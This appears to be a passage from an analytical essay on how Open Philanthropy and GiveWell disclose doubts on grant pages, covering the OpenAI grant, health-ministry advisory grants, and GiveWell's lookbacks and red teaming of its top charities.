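Critics raised this possibility within weeks. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Ben Hoffman (2017) argued that OpenAI did harm whether or not its research led towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If it did, OpenAI would be a credible competitor to DeepMind, pushing it to rush and neglect safety, and OpenAI's published results would help less careful groups catch up. If it did not, OpenAI would draw money and talent away from organisations working directly on the problem. Hoffman thought the second case more likely in 2017, but OpenAI's later rise has made the first more important.

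Some readers disputed the idea of a two-sided race. Google and Facebook had large AI research groups before OpenAI existed, and one commenter thought that DeepMind's victories at the board game Go had done far more than OpenAI to spur investment in Asia. Others argued that researchers would take safety more seriously if a leading lab worked on it. These replies weaken the claim that OpenAI alone created a race, but they don't show that adding another well-funded competitor had no effect.

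The argument returned in 2024, when one critic wrote that nobody involved in the grant should make decisions about AI safety again. The critic cited OpenAI's spending of $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. On those numbers, OpenAI spent about $32 million that year, and $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy would have covered nearly a third of it.

The grant sped up OpenAI only to the extent that other money would not have replaced it. In an earlier discussion, a defender of the grant who had reviewed correspondence from 2016 said that without Open Philanthropy, OpenAI would certainly still have existed and would most likely have raised its next round of funding sooner. The defender hoped the grant had slowed things down. A sceptic answered that research of this kind depends partly on luck, so extra money buys more attempts at a breakthrough. Neither could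 measure the effect. Others thought the money mattered less than the implied endorsement, which may have encouraged people concerned about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI.

Karnofsky had given his own answer on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress is bad, all else equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about these risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He denied that the grant had done more harm than good, and stressed that much of its purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in OpenAI's early decisions. The concern about faster progress was the main argument against the grant, and Open Philanthropy could have put it on its page in 2017.

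### A board seat and a promised review

Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one at the end of the three years, to help it decide whether to renew the grant. It would ask whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, and whether OpenAI looked like a significant positive force for reducing risk. These questions addressed the purpose of the grant more directly than the ones it planned to ask about the Future of Humanity Institute.

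Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the three-year review. Years later, people arguing about the grant still had to speculate about what Karnofsky had done on the board. One commenter recalled an Open Philanthropy staff member saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from describing them. If so, Open Philanthropy had chosen a form of influence whose results it could not easily report.

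One of the relationships on the 2017 page turned out to matter. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board, citing a potential conflict of interest, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, helped launch the rival AI company Anthropic. Nobody could have predicted Anthropic in detail, but a reservation about close ties to a few OpenAI employees would have been specific and easy to check later.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The critic of 2024 took this as evidence that the grant had bought little control over OpenAI. Another participant replied that Altman might well have stayed out, and that people would then have judged the grant's influence very differently. A third thought that losing the board seat had destroyed the value of the deal, and was surprised that keeping the seat had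 not been a higher priority. Open Philanthropy's page, which explained how it would gain influence, did not explain how it might lose that influence.

### Less disclosure, shorter entries

Open Philanthropy soon stopped publishing the kind of disclosure that makes the OpenAI page informative. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, since August 2017 it has generally left staff members' relationships with grantees off its public pages, and it removed most of the old disclosures. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere or that were important to the basic case for a grant. Staff still had to tell the people who approved grants about these relationships. Open Philanthropy reasonably wanted to protect the privacy of its staff and grantees, but readers can no longer see which grants these ties might have influenced. Coefficient Giving now acknowledges in general terms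 that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants.

The descriptions of AI grants also shrank. In its last years under the old name, Open Philanthropy summarised a $3 million grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation in two sentences, which gave the amount, the two-year term and the group's work in AI advocacy. It described a $130,000 grant to ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, as support for testing whether AI agents can break through published defences against attack. For a $5 million gift to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, it said that RAND's president would decide how to spend the money, and it listed some of the uses he had chosen. Open Philanthropy expressed no doubts in any of these descriptions. This is a small sample, so other recent AI grants may have longer pages with reservations.

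Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* describes a separate database for each of its funds, covering the vast majority of their grants. Entries usually appear within a few months. In rare cases, Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a grant because publicity could endanger the grantee, compromise its privacy, or make its work much less effective. An outsider who tallied AI safety funding in 2026 could count the published grants but did not know the total value of the unpublished ones.

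Around the end of 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance staff gave an unusually direct account of some limits on what the organization could fund and say. Good Ventures had indicated that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy recommended such projects to other donors instead, though the boundaries were unclear and might change. The staff member also said colleagues often disagreed about which grants were good enough, and later added that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view of AI risk.

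These disagreements make it harder to write a single list of doubts for the whole organisation, though a page could still report that staff were divided. A donor's unwillingness to fund certain work is harder for readers to detect, because it mostly affects grants that never appear in the database. One commenter argued that such a dominant funder should say plainly what it won't fund, so that people could decide whether to look for other donors or choose a different career.

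## Do the stated doubts matter? GiveWell's recent grants and its later checks

Open Philanthropy's AI entries got shorter, but GiveWell still publishes long grant pages with lists of reservations. GiveWell has also begun to compare the results of old grants with what it expected, so outsiders can check whether the doubts it listed were the ones that mattered.

One can easily argue that these lists are ritual hedging. A funder that admits to five doubts looks honest, and readers who trust it may check its work less. If a critic raises one of those doubts, the funder can reply that it has already considered it. The funder can also say it gave fair warning if the grant fails, or claim good judgement if it succeeds. The list can do all this without changing the grant. Grant pages also describe grants that went ahead, so readers see only doubts that didn't stop a grant. Critics have rarely addressed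 these sections directly, though, and have mostly attacked the grants themselves.

However, a doubt can greatly lower a funder's estimate of a grant's value and still leave the grant worth making. Suppose a $1 million grant would do $10 million worth of good if it succeeded, and worries about local politics lower the funder's estimate of the chance of success from 60% to 30%. The expected benefit falls from $6 million to $3 million, which is still three times the cost. Readers can't tell such a doubt from hedging unless the funder shows its numbers, changes the amount or terms (as Open Philanthropy did with MIRI), or checks the doubt later.

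### Advisers for six health ministries

In April 2025, after the United States cut its foreign health aid, GiveWell and Open Philanthropy jointly paid for small teams, called technical support units, to advise African health ministries. The teams would find out where funding had been cut, look for savings, advise on which programmes did the most good per dollar, and seek new money. The Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), a global health nonprofit, received $4,657,500 for a year's work in Burkina Faso, Malawi, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia. PATH, another health nonprofit, received $1,529,231 for 18 months' work in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

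GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI) Technical Support Units (TSUs) (April 2025)* (2025) lists five reservations. The teams might achieve little, because ministries might already have done some of the work, ignore the advice for political reasons, or be constrained by conditions on World Bank loans. The grant might also replace other donors' money, and it might in effect pay for teams in other countries, whose governments GiveWell had not consulted. GiveWell had not looked closely at rival organisations, and it was unsure whether ministries could continue the analysis after the advisers left.

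Four of these doubts reappear, often word for word, in GiveWell's *PATH Technical Support Unit (TSU) (April 2025)* (2025). The two grants bought the same service and shared most of its risks, so the repetition doesn't necessarily mean GiveWell listed the doubts out of habit. GiveWell added that conflict and political instability in Congo could make the work harder. It also thought PATH's grant was less likely to replace other funding, because another funder of such teams had not put Congo on its initial list.

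GiveWell roughly estimated that the advisers would do 13 to 28 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor households. It assumed that a team costing $700,000 to $2 million would make $20–40 million of government spending 12–14% more cost-effective by moving it to better uses, and a further 4–30% by finding savings. It also assumed the team would attract $2–20 million in new funding. GiveWell called the numbers "highly subjective" and made the grants mainly for other reasons, such as strong interest from officials. To show that modest success would be enough, GiveWell calculated what a $1 million team would need to achieve to reach GiveWell's usual bar of ten times cash. But the success in that example was not modest, because it included $8 million of new funding, eight times the team's cost.

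Some of the doubts affected the estimate or the terms. GiveWell reduced its estimate to allow for other funders and improvements that governments might have made anyway. It also required letters of support from the ministries and asked for plans for handing over the work. But the letters were due a month after CHAI signed the contract, and GiveWell did not explain what would happen if a ministry refused. It left open the questions about rival organisations and other governments because it wanted to move quickly.

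GiveWell disclosed near the bottom of the page that CHAI's chief executive, Neil Buddy Shah, had been GiveWell's managing director, and that it had consulted him during the investigation. It did not list this among its reservations. As with the OpenAI grant, readers have to connect the relationship to the relevant doubt themselves. Here, the doubt is that GiveWell had not seriously compared CHAI with its rivals.

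GiveWell made more testable statements about a much smaller grant that month. *University of Warwick* (2025) describes a $13,580 grant to recruit policymakers from poor countries to answer researchers' surveys. One reservation was that the policymakers might not want to join. GiveWell put the chance of recruiting at least ten by August 2025 at 60%, at least twenty at 40%, and at least thirty at 20%. It published no such forecasts for CHAI's grant, which was more than 300 times as large.

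### A critic who got there first

In June 2025, before GiveWell published its pages on the advisers, a critic living in Uganda argued that the grants did not suit GiveWell. Donors had paid for technical support to governments since the 1950s, but he found little good evidence that it worked. He thought political bargaining decided most budgets, so he doubted that ministry officials cared much about data. He also thought that $2.5 million should have covered the whole project, and that it could have waited three to six months for deeper analysis.

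The critic had doubts about his own argument. He thought the grants were probably better than 80% of those in global health, said he was quite likely to be wrong, and admitted that he had given GiveWell only 24 hours to comment. These admissions are open to the same suspicion as GiveWell's, since they take little effort and make an attack sound fair. But he did withdraw his complaint that GiveWell had missed the chance to run a randomised trial, after commenters explained that six countries were too few for one.

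GiveWell replied that the uncertainty differed from that of its other grants "in degree, not kind". The money came from its All Grants Fund, which may support riskier work, and GiveWell did not expect a longer investigation to settle much. This is a fair answer to the charge that the grants betrayed donors' trust, but it is less convincing about the evidence. GiveWell's case for its top charities draws on randomised trials, while its case for the advisers rested on conversations with officials and a model it gave little weight.

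GiveWell also conceded in its reply that the evidence for such teams was thin. Yet the reservations on the grant pages, published later, listed several ways the teams might fail without mentioning the lack of good research on earlier teams. The critic thought the pages added little to the discussion. He found the estimates of redirected spending and new money very optimistic, but thought GiveWell had been too cautious in assuming a 50% chance that another funder would have paid. He would have put it at 20–30%.

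His most useful objection was to how GiveWell planned to follow up. It would ask CHAI and PATH to report on hiring, which recommendations ministries adopted, and how officials made decisions, then compare these reports with what other people told it. The critic guessed that between a quarter and three quarters of such teams achieve nothing useful, but expected nearly every organisation to report success. He suggested that GiveWell's own staff judge the results, using measures they had chosen in advance and not shown to the grantees.

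GiveWell's experience in Tanzania shows how hard this would be. In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), staff described a grant to help the government supply amoxicillin, an antibiotic for pneumonia. Availability in health facilities rose from about 50% in 2017 to 90% in 2022. Medicines that the grant did not cover also became more available, but more slowly. GiveWell took the difference as some evidence that the grant had helped, but could not be confident how much credit the grantee deserved. Improvements in a ministry's decisions are harder to measure than the availability of a medicine. CHAI now has until the end of 2026 to finish its work, so a full review is some way off.

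### New Incentives: the right doubt, with a happy result

New Incentives, the start-up that once paid pregnant women with HIV, had switched by 2020 to paying caregivers in northern Nigeria to have their infants vaccinated. A family could receive about $11 over five clinic visits. GiveWell (2021) recommended a grant of $16.8 million, which Open Philanthropy paid. Open Philanthropy's *New Incentives* (2021) explained that it was following GiveWell's advice, so GiveWell's review of the charity is the place to look for the original doubts.

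GiveWell's *New Incentives* (2020), last updated in 2022, lists several "major open questions". Readers can compare these with what GiveWell later reported in *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) and in the first version of the detailed review, *Lookback* (2025).

| Doubt in the 2020 review | What GiveWell later reported |
|---|---|
| Rapid growth might change the cost per child | The cost fell from about $40 to about $20 |
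| New Incentives might grow more slowly than planned | Enrolment rose from about 71,000 children in 2020 to 1.5 million in 2023 |
| The effect would be harder to measure at a larger scale | GiveWell still relied mainly on the original trial |
| Government opposition might stop the work | Some federal officials remained sceptical, but the programme spread from three states to nine |
| Families might refuse vaccines once payments ended | GiveWell lowered its estimates by 11–30% for states the programme might enter next |

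The first doubt mattered most. GiveWell had expected the grant to avert about 4,300 deaths and now estimates 7,900, mainly because enrolling each child cost half as much as expected. It had identified the right uncertainty but did not know which way the cost would move. GiveWell attributes the lower cost to economies of scale, the charity's own savings and the falling value of Nigeria's currency, but had not investigated the causes in depth, so some of the success may have been luck.

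The new figure is also an estimate, because nobody measured averted deaths directly. GiveWell acknowledged in the webinar that it had no new trial and was extrapolating from the old one. The lookback is a good check on costs and enrolment, but a weaker check on whether the programme still changes as many families' behaviour as it did in the trial.

Fraud and vaccine shortages, which GiveWell had not listed among its major questions, both increased. GiveWell says that the 2020 review mentioned fraud only as a possible side effect, and that it is now one of its main reservations. It estimated that repeat enrolments, which let caregivers collect the money twice, had risen from 5% to about 11%. In May 2022 GiveWell forecast a 25% chance that clinics would have more than 15 vaccine shortages per 100 clinic days in the second half of the year, and they had about 60. It judged only 8 of its 21 forecasts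 about New Incentives accurate, and none of the 21 was about the cost per child.

GiveWell's first lookback contained a large mistake, which GiveWell found twelve days after publishing the results on 9 July 2025. It had miscalculated the cost of averting a death, so it estimated that its $120 million in grants to New Incentives had averted about 27,000 deaths when the figure should have been about 45,000. GiveWell also decided that this total was misleading because it included money New Incentives had not yet spent. The corrected version focuses on the first grant.

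The critic of the advisers' grants had also checked the 27,000 figure and thought it was too high. Vicky, a research associate at GiveWell, replied that he had used one year's enrolment for grants that covered about seven years. He accepted this, and GiveWell reworded the passage that had misled him. GiveWell's own staff found the larger error, which was in the opposite direction.

In its other early lookback, GiveWell found a much worse result. It had expected a vitamin A programme in Nigeria to avert 2,200 deaths but now puts the figure at about 450. Fewer children lacked the vitamin than it had thought, and more would have received supplements without the programme.

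### Chlorine dispensers: a doubt missing from the list

In January 2022 GiveWell recommended up to $64.7 million for Evidence Action, a nonprofit that installs chlorine dispensers beside village water sources in Kenya, Malawi and Uganda. The "Risks and reservations" section of GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program* (2022) lists the limits of the evidence behind GiveWell's estimates, the unusual length of the grant, and the weaker case for Kenya. Because of the doubt about Kenya, the grant, which Open Philanthropy funded, covered three years of maintenance there instead of four and included no money for an orderly exit.

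Evidence Action installed about as many dispensers as planned, but GiveWell said in the webinar that it now thinks the number of people treating their water was only about a third of its earlier estimate. Evidence Action's monitoring had overstated use, probably because fieldworkers departed from the rules for choosing households and reading chlorine tests.

GiveWell did not list this risk among its reservations. It had called Evidence Action's monitoring strong, and it made the grant partly because it expected to receive high-quality data. It left the detailed uncertainties about its estimates to a separate report, but someone who read only the grant page would have been reassured about the data.

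GiveWell discovered the problem partly by chance. Another study it had funded in Kenya covered some of the same areas and found much less chlorine in people's water. GiveWell and Evidence Action then each arranged independent surveys. Evidence Action's *Following the Evidence Even When It's Hard* announced that the nonprofit would keep only 55% of its dispenser programme in Uganda. Evidence Action expects about 470,000 of the 1.8 million people within reach of the remaining dispensers to use them.

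### What red teaming turned up

GiveWell had searched for its own errors more systematically in 2023, when it assigned staff to "red team" its four top charities by looking for flaws in the case for each. They found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, estimates that the exercise added about $37 million of grants in 2024 and prevented about $20 million, which together equal about a sixth of the roughly $340 million total. These figures are rough because GiveWell had to guess how much of each change was due to red teaming.

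Most of the changes in funding came from correcting one mistake, GiveWell's reliance on a single source for how many people die of each disease in each place. After comparing several sources, GiveWell directed more than $29 million to malaria programmes in Chad and decided not to renew a $20 million bednet campaign in the Nigerian state of Anambra. The other mistakes were failing to allow for people who would get nets or medicines elsewhere, overlooking overlaps between programmes, and talking too little to outside experts.

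GiveWell already knew about all ten of the other areas and had chosen to work on other things. This suggests that writing down a doubt does not reliably lead a funder to deal with it. The clearest case is the fear that families would stop vaccinating when New Incentives stopped paying. In its review of the charity, GiveWell said this was unlikely to cancel out much of the benefit, but that it had not investigated in detail. The red team later called the delay in studying the question a mistake. When GiveWell did study it, it lowered its estimates for new states and became somewhat less willing to expand the programme. The doubt was sincere and important enough to affect decisions, but GiveWell published it about three years before acting on it.

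A second listed doubt mattered less. One of the main reservations in GiveWell's *New Incentives* (2023), on a $12.6 million grant made that May, was that vaccines might work less well in northern Nigeria than where researchers had tested them. The red team also thought GiveWell had neglected this question. GiveWell then consulted experts and became less uncertain, but reported that the work had not substantially changed its grants.

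The other main reservation in 2023 was the shortage of data on New Incentives' effect at a larger scale. When GiveWell later compared the charity's surveys with a national one, the national survey generally showed smaller changes in vaccination. The samples were small and often covered areas where New Incentives did not operate, so the comparison doesn't show that the programme had weakened. The mistake about disease data, which had the largest effect on funding, was not among GiveWell's main doubts about New Incentives in 2020 or 2023.

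The doubt about replacing other funders' money looks most like a formality. The red team wanted GiveWell to find out how often this happens. GiveWell commissioned a $197,000 outside review but postponed most of the other work, because cuts to American aid were changing what other funders did. GiveWell rated its own progress at 5 out of 10. The same doubt appears on the April 2025 grant pages for CHAI, PATH and the University of Warwick. For Warwick, the smallest of the three grants, GiveWell had asked Open Philanthropy and learned of a 75% chance that Open Philanthropy would have funded the grant.
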